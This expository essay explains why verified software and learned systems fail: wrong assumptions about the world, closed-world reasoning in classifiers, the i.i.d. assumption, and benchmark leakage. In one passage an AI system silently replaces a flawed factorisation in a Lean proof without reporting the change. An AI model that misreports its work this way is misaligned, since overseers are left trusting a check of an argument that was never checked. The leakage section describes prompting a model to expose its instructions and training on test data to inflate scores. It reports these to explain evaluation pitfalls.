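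Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has long argued that most accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them. Typically the designers assumed something false about the equipment or did not consider a situation that later arose. She bases this judgement on accident investigations, and accidents are not a fair sample of all errors, because testing removes many programming mistakes before a system goes into use. But if she is right, proving that a program meets its specification would prevent only a minority of these accidents.

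### What testers found in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for errors in three programs that come with proofs. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one crashes. The computers have to agree on the order of changes even when messages arrive late, and the rules for this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly. The team read the code and specifications, and tested the programs on networks that duplicated and reordered messages.

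Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified research prototypes. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the protocols, despite searching for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have prevented the errors they were meant to prevent. Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising far from three prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs they missed.

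One of the bugs is a clear case of a false W. A program called Chapar was proved to ensure that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. The proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent messages by a method that can deliver them twice. In the test, one user stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". Another user read "Request" and stored "Reply" in a second place. The network then delivered the old "NA" message again, so a third user saw "Reply" next to "NA", without the request it answered.

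A bug in another program, IronFleet, was in the specification. Its servers carried out each request exactly once, even if a message arrived twice, but the specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and had not intended the guarantee to include this protection. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports similar problems in other software, where some of the final checks in a specification were unreachable, so they could never fail. Some of these errors had lasted for years.

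The evidence from compilers is more favourable to proofs. A compiler translates a program that people can read into machine instructions, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote a tool that generated random programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and suspected any compiler whose output differed from the majority. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

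These compilers included CompCert, which has a proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning. Its errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on the blog of Richard Lipton, one of the 1979 critics, quotes the team as saying that the verified part had none of the bugs they had found in the same part of all the other compilers. The team also reported that after about six years of processor time they could find no wrong translations in the newest version.

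John Regehr, a member of the team, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no errors. In the second run he found none in two ordinary compilers either, so by then this kind of test barely distinguished them from CompCert. People have since found other bugs in CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) report in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that most were in the last stage, which writes out the machine's instructions and which the proof assumes is correct.

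### A secure handshake and an insecure network

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford University proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack on the handshake that let an eavesdropper read traffic on many devices.

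After receiving the third message, the phone installs the key and starts numbering its data packets. For each packet, it uses the key and the packet's number to produce a stream of random-looking bits, which it combines with the data. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. An attacker who blocked the fourth message could therefore make the phone install the same key twice and restart the numbering. The phone then encrypted new packets with bits it had already used.

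Suppose the phone encrypts two messages, m₁ and m₂, with the same bits k. The attacker receives m₁ ⊕ k and m₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ means adding bits without carrying, so that anything added to itself gives zero. Adding the two encrypted messages removes k:

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

If the attacker can guess one message, perhaps because it is a standard greeting from a website, the other follows at once.

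The 2005 theorem is still true. It rules out an attacker learning the key or forging the handshake's messages, and this attacker does neither. But the proof's model did not cover when the phone installs the key, and users wanted their traffic kept private, which requires more than keeping the key secret.

Errors also turn up in verified material. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with machine-checked proofs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in a key-exchange method. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by a developer of one of these libraries, acknowledges repeated bugs in unverified parts but states that large verified components have stayed free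 of them. Kobeissi's four cases seem to contradict this, unless a mistake in the specification doesn't count as a bug in the component.

### Proofs that AI systems write

AI systems now write long proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Proofs that no human has read line by line have become common, though De Millo and colleagues thought such proofs worthless. For instance, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. On its own, that theorem would also hold for a program that left all data unchanged.

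The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), removed the proofs from lean-zip and had another AI agent attack the program with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two errors elsewhere. The first was in the unverified code that reads archives, which did not check the size stated in a file, so a 156-byte file could exhaust the computer's memory. The second was in the software that runs every Lean program. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24. For the largest n that a 64-bit machine can represent, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the machine stores as 23. The program then reserved only 23 bytes and could write far more data than would fit.

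Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made the proof checker Lean accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. According to the newsletter Computer Things, such bugs are much rarer than every other way that verified code goes wrong. One of its examples of these other failures is a function called "inc", short for increment, that subtracts one but is still provably correct if the specification requires only that it turn an integer into an integer.

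Mistakes in the statement are harder to catch, because Lean checks whether a proof establishes its statement, not whether the statement says what its writer meant. *Lean Atlas* (2026) lists common differences, such as a missing assumption or a substituted goal, and cites many cases from attempts to translate the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems into Lean. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of learning from data, three false statements survived several rounds of review by an AI system. The system kept failing to prove them and rewriting the proofs, and only a person, who built counterexamples, noticed that the statements were wrong. For *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the human authors checked the statements against their original results.

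A correct statement with a correct Lean proof can still come with a faulty explanation. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI system a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They also gave it a wrong argument that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The system used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without reporting the change, and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

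Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a solution can blow up, meaning its velocity grows without limit in a finite time. In one step, the written proof controls a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, whereas the Lean proof needs m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean check establishes the theorem.

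The theorem is about equations that model a fluid, and Lean can check its proof without any information about what water is made of. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous and leave out its molecules, so they no longer describe water near a blow-up, where the speed grows without limit in the equations but cannot in a real fluid.

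## The closed-world assumption and unknown unknowns

Physicists can tell roughly when the Navier–Stokes equations stop describing water, but the designers of the Thule warning program had no similar way to tell that their model would fail on echoes from the moon. In Jackson's scheme, their error was in the second half of W, the assumption that nothing except a missile returns missile-like echoes. An engineer can check the first half by studying missiles, but checking the second half means considering everything else that might return an echo.

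Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the closed-world assumption, under which a statement counts as false if the database neither contains it nor implies it. Programs often depend on this kind of assumption even though nobody has written it down.

### Flights missing from a timetable

Suppose an airline's database contains three flights and one rule:

- Flight 203 goes from Toronto to Vancouver.
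- Flight 410 goes from Toronto to Paris.
- Flight 55 goes from Paris to Toulouse.
- All flights from Toronto to Paris serve meals.

The database implies that flight 410 serves meals, although it has no entry for this. A traveller asks whether any flight goes directly from Vancouver to Toulouse. The database neither lists nor implies one, so the answer is no under the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, which ordinary logic follows, the question has no answer yet, because the four lines in the database are compatible with such a flight.

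If the airline adds "Flight 103 goes from Vancouver to Toulouse", the answer changes from no to yes. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, where a conclusion proved from four statements still follows after a fifth is added. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic if a new fact can remove an old conclusion.

Without this assumption, an airline that serves 200 cities would have to record whether a direct flight connects each of 19,900 pairs of cities, even though most pairs have none. But Reiter warned that leaving out the negative facts "presumes total knowledge" of the subject, though he thought that presumption reasonable in most applications. It is reasonable for a timetable, because the airline decides which flights exist and lists all of them.

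The closed-world assumption is not reasonable for a list of things that return radar echoes. If the list contains missiles, aircraft, meteors and the aurora but omits the moon, the assumption implies, wrongly, that the moon returns no echo.

The closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction. If a database records that an echo came from either a missile or the moon, but not which, neither possibility can be proved from the database. Both therefore count as false under the assumption, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a large class of consistent databases, whose statements never leave such a choice open.

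### The qualification problem

John McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* describes a related difficulty, called the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowing boat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Anyone who tries to list every such condition in a rule for using the boat will make the rule almost impossible to apply, and somebody else will still think of another condition.

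McCarthy gives the example of a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone suggests walking to a bridge. When told that there is no bridge in the puzzle's description, he replies that nothing in the description excludes one. He then rejects the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Ordinary logic cannot prove him wrong, because the description doesn't exclude these possibilities either.

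People usually get past such objections by default reasoning, which means drawing the usual conclusion unless a known fact stands in the way. The boat will do unless something prevents its use. Circumscription is McCarthy's way of making this exact. It assumes that the only things with a property P are those that must have it, given the facts. If A(P) stands for the facts about P, and Φ is any other property, the rule is

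[A(Φ) and ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if the facts remain true when Φ replaces P, and everything with Φ also has P, then nothing else has P.

In the radar example, P is "returns missile-like echoes", Φ is "is a missile", and the only recorded fact is that missiles have P. Replacing P with Φ turns this fact into "missiles are missiles", which is true, and every missile has P. The rule therefore implies that only missiles return missile-like echoes, which is the false half of W. If an engineer adds the fact that the moon returns such echoes, the replacement also gives "the moon is a missile", which is false, so the old conclusion no longer follows. The rule then implies that only missiles and the moon return such echoes.

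Circumscription also avoids the contradiction in the either-or case. Given "a missile or the moon", it implies that exactly one of them was the source.

With this method, engineers can add an exception by stating one new fact, without rewriting the rules. But someone still has to think of the exception, and the program must have terms for it. McCarthy partly addressed this by including a general category of things that may prevent the boat's use, which lets a program represent an unnamed fault. Circumscription still treats that category as empty unless the facts require otherwise. He therefore regarded the conclusion as a conjecture for a real river, and suggested that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it.

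### MYCIN and cholera

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that MYCIN scored better at this task than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. Its vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but had no terms for illness or death.

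If a user entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die from the untreated diarrhoea long before the two weeks were over. To add the exception "unless the patient will die first", a programmer would have had to give MYCIN a way to represent death. A special rule for cholera would have been easier to add, but the programmer would have had to notice the problem first.

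MYCIN handled unfamiliar bacteria more safely. Scientists came to understand the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and a doctor who entered a name that wasn't in the program got the reply "unrecognized response". The doctor could see that the program could not help, whereas the cholera recommendation looked like any other. McCarthy expected a physician to notice what was missing from that recommendation, so the program's safety depended partly on its users.

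### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a possibility that the designers or the system represent without knowing whether it will occur, or in what form. They can give it a probability or write a rule for it. An unknown unknown is a possibility that neither represents, so it has no probability and no rule. Representing a possibility means including it in the model used for the design, and knowing about it from another context is not enough.

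By this definition, the birds on the DEW Line were a known unknown, because the Flutter designers had built a filter for them. The moon was an unknown unknown for the Thule warning program, even though other engineers knew that it returned radar echoes. Whether something is an unknown unknown therefore depends on whose model is in question.

Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, distinguishes what designers know from what their system can represent. One of his examples is a self-driving car encountering a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel in the middle. Before the Onewheel was invented, it was an unknown unknown to both the designers and the car. Once it was on sale, the designers could know about it, but the car's software still had no category for it.

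The designers can prepare for such objects without foreseeing each one, for example by programming the car to slow down near anything it cannot identify. The appearance of something unfamiliar on the road is then a known unknown, although the Onewheel may still be an unknown unknown. Slowing down this way works only if the software detects when it cannot identify an object, and a common way of building classifiers makes this difficult.

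### Probabilities over a fixed list

A classifier is a learned system that assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels. Typically it calculates a score s for every label and turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The probabilities a classifier gives its labels add up to one for every input, including inputs that fit none of the labels. This is a closed-world assumption, because the classifier gives no probability to anything other than those labels.

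A classifier that labels radar echoes "missile", "aircraft" or "meteor" might give the moon's echo scores of 3, 0 and 0. The probability of "missile" is then exp(3) / [exp(3) + 1 + 1], or about 0.91. Scores of −7, −10 and −10 give the same probability, because only the differences between scores matter. So a probability of 0.91 could mean that the echo closely resembles a missile's, or that it resembles nothing on the list and "missile" is the least bad match.

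At best, 0.91 is the probability of a missile if the source is on the list. To get the probability of a missile without that condition, somebody has to multiply by the probability that the source is on the list:

P(missile) = 0.91 × P(source is on the list)

If only one in a hundred echoes like this one comes from something on the list, the result is less than one percent. The classifier doesn't estimate how often such echoes come from something on the list.

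Dietterich met this problem in a project that identified stream insects in order to measure pollution. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the classifier trained on them was about 90 percent accurate. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and samples also contain leaves and rubbish. The team estimated that, at the setting where the two error rates were equal, the classifier would reject about 20 percent of insects from the 54 groups and accept about 20 percent of insects from other groups. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until somebody solved the problem of unfamiliar insects.

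Adding an "other" label helps only to the extent that its training examples resemble the inputs the model later receives. Developers can gather many pictures of dogs, but no collection will cover everything that is not a dog.

### Attempts to open the list

In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the task a formal definition. In open-set recognition, some kinds of object appear only in the test, and the system has to be able to answer "unknown". They measured how open a test is by

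openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)]

A class is a kind of object, and a target class is one the system has to recognise. In the most open experiment, the test had 88 classes, each of which served in turn as the target, and the training data included three other classes. The openness was 1 − √(6/176), or about 82 percent.

A standard classifier of the time, the linear support vector machine, treated each picture as a point in space and divided the space with a flat boundary. If dogs were on one side, it labelled everything on that side a dog, however far it was from any dog in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues added a second boundary parallel to the first and accepted only points between the two. At 82 percent openness, their method produced 8,129 fewer false identifications than the standard one across tests on all 88 classes. Both methods got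 worse as openness increased. The space between two parallel boundaries is infinite in the other directions, so the new method could still accept a point very far from any dog.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) is about finding errors in systems already in use. It uses "unknown unknown" for any case that a system gets wrong with high confidence. This differs from the definition above, and "confident error" is a clearer name for it. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours confidently labels a white dog a cat, although its designers know that white dogs exist.

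Their method starts with the cases to which a classifier has given one chosen label with more than 65 percent confidence. It groups cases with similar features and confidence. A person labels one case from each group, and the method then selects more cases from the groups where this reveals errors. In the experiments, the person could label at most 20 percent of the cases. On pictures of cats and dogs, the method selected many white and brown dogs and few white cats, which the classifier usually labeled correctly.

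On all four datasets that Lakkaraju and colleagues tried, errors were more concentrated in a few groups than they would have been in random groups of the same sizes. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the errors are spread, was 32 to 37 percent lower. They acknowledge that the method is no better than blind search if the recorded features cannot describe what the errors have in common. The method also examines only cases that somebody has collected.

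DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme called SAIL-ON to build systems that cope with novelty. The programme counted something as novel if it violated the assumptions in a system's model of the world, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams built systems and six other teams tested them. The testers kept the novel situations secret because designers can only choose test cases they have already thought of.

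One test used the board game Monopoly. The testers changed something during a series of 100 games and kept the change for the rest of the series. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe a program that kept track of rents, dice odds and other quantities, and updated its strategy when they changed. It won 76 percent of its games against three simple opponents before any change. The results afterwards depended on what the testers had altered:

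| Change | Trials in which the program detected it | Games won afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New values, such as different rents | 75–90% | 62–94% |
| New kinds of object or action | 40–48% | 29–71% |
| Rearranged properties on the board | 32–52% | 75–82% |

The program was better at detecting new values of quantities it already tracked than at detecting new kinds of things, as expected from the argument about vocabulary. On the hardest of the new kinds, it won only 29 percent of its games, when four equally good players would each win 25 percent. But when the properties were moved, it often failed to detect the change and still won about as often as before. Holder and colleagues likewise report that, across the research programme, coping with a novelty does not directly depend on detecting it.

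The designers did not know about these surprises, but the testers had to think of them or build the software that generated them. No such test can measure how a system responds to something that nobody involved has imagined.

### Systems without a fixed list

Developers pretrain many recent systems on enormous collections of text and images from the internet, and the systems can then describe a picture in ordinary language instead of choosing from a short list of labels. *Open-World Vision*, the description of a 2026 workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, presents this training as a move away from the closed-world approach. Dietterich judges that such systems can represent almost exactly what their designers know. One might therefore object that they no longer have a closed world.

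The objection is largely right about vocabulary. A system of this kind can describe a Onewheel as a board with one wheel, even if its training data contained no picture of one. It also has words for patients and death, so it can express what was wrong with MYCIN's advice. A system that writes text still assigns probabilities that add up to one across a fixed list of word fragments, but those fragments can form any sentence, so the list hardly limits what the system can describe.

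Developers can easily reintroduce the closed-world assumption, though. If a hospital uses such a system to sort scans into five diagnoses and converts its scores into probabilities over those five, a sixth disease gets zero probability. The hospital can avoid this by allowing "none of these" or a free-text description as an answer, but this only helps if the system uses that option when none of the five diagnoses fits.

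A large vocabulary also does not ensure that a system will consider the right possibility. The engineers at Thule all had a word for the moon but did not account for it. In Go, the rules are complete and a program can represent every legal position, yet Holder and colleagues cite a style of attack, based on cyclic patterns, that works because Go programs evaluate some positions badly.

Some things are also new to everyone, as COVID-19 was in chest X-rays, an example Dietterich mentions. A system trained in 2018 might have correctly described the shadows in a COVID-19 patient's lungs, but nobody could have taught it which disease caused them or how that disease would develop. Doctors first had to identify the disease and collect scans from people who had it.

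## The assumption that future data will resemble past data

A test score measures how well a system handles the cases in the test. To predict from that score how the system will handle later cases, developers usually assume that all cases, past and future, come independently from one unchanging distribution. This is called the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. A system trained on chest X-rays from 2018 could have scored very well on other X-rays from 2018, but that score would not have measured how well it handled COVID-19, which was absent from both sets.

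Drawing balls from a bag fits the assumption if somebody puts each ball back and shakes the bag before the next draw. The draws are identically distributed because the bag's contents stay the same, and independent because no draw affects another.

### What a test on 10,000 cases shows

Suppose a learned system sorts radar echoes into "missile" and "not missile", and gets 500 of 10,000 test cases wrong. Its measured error is 5 percent. Its true error is the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution, which nobody can observe directly. Under the i.i.d. assumption, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be. For n test cases and any margin t,

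P(|true error − measured error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5 percent and solving for t gives

t = √[ln(2/0.05) / 2n] = √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014

So with 95 percent confidence, the true error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured error, or between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. At least 95 in 100 randomly drawn test sets of this size would give a measured error that close to the true error, but the rest could be badly misleading. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares drawing a misleading test set to a fair coin happening to land heads a thousand times in a row.

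The margin depends only on the number of test cases, not on what the echoes look like or how the system works. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the margin. This holds only if developers did not use the test cases to build or choose the system.

The cases also have to be independent. If 10,000 X-rays came from 100 patients, with 100 almost identical images of each, a system would tend to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. The test would then contain only about 100 independent cases, and the margin would be nearly 14 points.

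### From testing to training

Training picks one rule out of many because it did well on the training data, so its error on those data tends to be lower than its error on new data. Seldin compares this to a coach who asks each archer for a single shot and sends the archer with the best shot to a competition. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck.

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a framework for this problem, called "probably approximately correct" learning, or PAC learning. "Probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the margin. A simple bound of this kind covers all the candidate rules at once. With M candidates and n training cases, there is a 95 percent chance that every candidate satisfies

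true error ≤ measured error + √[ln(M/0.05) / 2n]

With 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.2 points for a single rule and 2.9 points for the best of a million. The first figure is below 1.4 because this formula gives only an upper limit on the error. A large neural network has so many possible settings that this simple bound is useless for it, which is one reason developers keep separate test data. Both bounds depend on the i.i.d. assumption.

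### A model that says very little

The i.i.d. assumption is a model of the world in Smith's sense. It represents the world as a bag whose contents never change, leaving out seasons, new diseases and new inventions. In Jackson's scheme it belongs in W, with the other assumptions about the world. Mathematicians can prove Hoeffding's inequality without any evidence that data from a particular radar or hospital fit the assumption.

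The calculation gives the same result whether or not the assumption is true. If a missile detector made no mistakes on 10,000 recordings without a moonrise, the formula would put its true error at no more than 1.4 percent, even if the moon were about to rise.

This model is arguably still much safer than the ones Smith criticised. The designers of his drug program had to decide how absorption depends on weight, and the designers at Thule had to decide what could return an echo. Engineers who assume i.i.d. data don't have to make such decisions. If they had recorded echoes at Thule for a month, moonrise would have been in the data even if nobody had thought of it. After a month without an attack, they could have labelled every echo "not missile".

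Statisticians rely on the same advantage when they choose survey participants at random. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the debate to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed studying a sample instead of the whole population and some colleagues called the idea dangerous. A surveyor can make a sample match the population in known ways, such as occupation, but it may still differ in ways nobody has measured. Margaret Hogg, an early supporter of random selection, argued that only a random sample lets people reason from the features they have checked to those they cannot check. Random sampling therefore gives investigators some protection against their own omissions, which Smith's designers lacked.

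Random sampling offers protection only for the population sampled, such as people alive today. Nobody can randomly sample data that doesn't exist yet, such as next year's radar echoes.

People can test parts of the assumption once a system is in use. If the detector got 5 percent of its test cases wrong and then 9 percent of 10,000 cases in use, the 4-point gap would exceed the two margins of error combined, so the distribution has probably changed. This check requires the right answers for the new cases, and it detects the change only after the mistakes have happened, which may be good enough for a spam filter but not for automatic missile launch.

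The damage from a new source of cases also has a limit. Suppose a share e of the cases in use comes from a source that was absent from the training and test data, while the rest come from the old distribution. If L is the true error on the familiar cases and U the error on the unfamiliar ones, then

total error = (1 − e)L + eU ≤ L + e

because U cannot be more than 1. With a measured error of 5 percent, a margin of 1.4 points and e equal to 3 percent, the total error could be as high as 9.4 percent. A million test cases would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but the 3 points would remain, because none of those cases would come from the new source.

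This is reassuring if e is small and all mistakes are about equally serious. If one echo in 100,000 comes from the moon, the total error rises by at most a thousandth of a percentage point. But in an automatic launch system, that one echo could start a war while barely changing the average error.

### Hume's problem and the no-free-lunch theorems

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can justify the belief that the future will resemble the past. We cannot prove it by logic, because supposing that things will change involves no contradiction. We cannot infer it from experience either, because concluding that something will go on working because it has worked so far already assumes that the future resembles the past.

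Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, connect machine learning with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's later version of the problem of induction. An emerald is "grue" if it is green when observed before a certain date and blue when observed after it. Every emerald observed before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so the data alone give no reason to prefer either claim, though the two predict different colours afterwards.

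The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, look like a mathematical version of Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Whatever method the person uses, it makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Its average error is

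(1 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 8 = 1/2

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms predict unseen data equally well when averaged over all possible problems. On that average, a method that expects the past to continue does no better than guessing, and neither does one that expects the opposite.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion. Giving all eight histories equal weight amounts to assuming that earlier breakfasts carry no information about the next one. Learning is impossible in such a world, so every method does equally badly there, and Wolpert gave no good reason to think the real world is like that. They accept the weaker claim that no method using data alone does well in every situation where some other method would.

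They add that many standard methods need both data and a set of candidate rules that someone has chosen to suit the problem. Theorists can then prove that choosing the rule with the fewest training errors is better than choosing the one with the most, because given enough data, the rule with the fewest errors performs nearly as well as the best rule in the set. That justification is relative to the chosen set, much as Smith's "relative consistency" is relative to a model.

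The theorems concern inputs that did not appear in training, and they apply even if the distribution never changes. The test-set bound still holds, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any fixed rule, however it was found.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also discuss a reply to Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A hospital only needs reason to believe that next year's patients and scanners will resemble this year's in the ways that matter to its system. That belief rests on further assumptions, so Hume's problem remains, but the hospital can check part of the belief, for example by finding out whether it is about to buy a new scanner.

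### The charge of circularity

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, make the stronger claim that PAC learning is "epistemically circular" when the target is a true probability. Take a system that forecasts the chance of rain. The data record only whether it rained, and rain is compatible with a chance of 30, 50 or 90 percent, so nobody can count the forecast's errors without already knowing the true chance. The i.i.d. assumption avoids this problem by treating the observed days as having the same chance of rain, but that is itself a claim about the true probability.

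The charge of circularity does not apply to the missile detector's error rate, because people can count its mistakes once they know what caused each echo. Even for rain, "circular" seems too strong. Someone who assumes that a coin's bias never changes still has to flip the coin to find out what the bias is. Kim and Kang are right that no finite record can prove that future data will resemble past data, but Hume had already made that point.

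Their example of learning without the assumption is the probability of a sentence in a finite collection of everything people have said or written up to a given time. This works because the collection already contains the answer. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't cover sentences nobody has used yet, and those are the ones that need predicting.

These arguments imply that a larger test set cannot replace evidence that conditions will stay the same, though test results still have value.

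### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Even people who set out to reproduce a distribution can fail. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure, collecting Flickr photographs from about the same period and paying online workers to select the ones that showed a given object. The new test set had ten images for each of 1,000 kinds of object.

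Every classifier was less accurate on the new ImageNet images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83 to 72 percent. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain only a point or two of these drops. On new images for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

One suspicion was that developers had spent years adjusting their systems to the old test images. Newer systems should then have lost more than older ones, but they lost slightly less. The ImageNet results closely followed the line

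new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A system that scored 60 percent on the old test therefore lost about 13.6 points, and one that scored 80 percent lost about 11.4. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that adjustment had lowered every system's score by roughly the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new images were harder.

They had recorded what share of workers selected each image, and they built three test sets from the same pool of photographs using different rules:

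| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares in the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest for each kind of object | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule alone changed accuracy by about 14 points, even though all three sets had correct labels. It was still puzzling that the first set was so much harder than the original set, since workers had selected the original images at almost the same rate, 71 percent.

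In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to measurement noise. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so some doubtful images got high shares by luck. They compared the matching to flipping each coin in two piles ten times. One pile holds trick coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. A few of the fair coins will match the trick coins by landing heads all ten times, but they will land tails on about half of their later flips.

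The new pool from Flickr contained more doubtful images than ImageNet did, so more of them got into the new test set this way. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average share who said it matched its label was 85.2 percent for the original test set and 80.7 percent for the new one. After correcting for the noise, they estimated that only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

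Both teams therefore attribute most of the drop to a difference between the distributions, which Recht and colleagues had tried hard to avoid. These classifiers are from 2018 or earlier, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems. The old test was still a good guide to which classifier was better, because the classifiers' ranking hardly changed.

### Test questions in the training data

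The closest recent counterpart for language systems uses altered tasks instead of a rebuilt test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats an experiment called MaxxBench, in which small changes to the requirements or starting code of familiar test tasks sharply lower scores. Those changes were deliberate, so the drops are not directly comparable with ImageNet's.

They may also occur because developers train language systems on huge amounts of text, which can include the test questions. The test cases are then not independent of the training data, and the measured error is too low even if the cases in use never change. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student who saw the exam questions in advance. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers showed how easily this can happen by training GPT-2, a small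 system from 2019, on public test data. It got strong scores without any real gain in general ability.

One task in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. A hidden test checks that each part stays within a certain vocal range, but the instructions don't mention ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges. This suggests the hidden test had leaked into its training data, though the system might instead have learned standard vocal ranges from music textbooks.

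Leaks do not explain all high scores. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that Grok-3 scored 93.3 percent on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics contest that has new problems every year. Test designers can also check for leaks by keeping some problems private. *GIM* (2026) keeps 205 private, so a system that does much better on the public problems has probably seen them. This comparison can reveal leaks, but it doesn't show whether the problems resemble what users will ask.

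### When a system changes its own data

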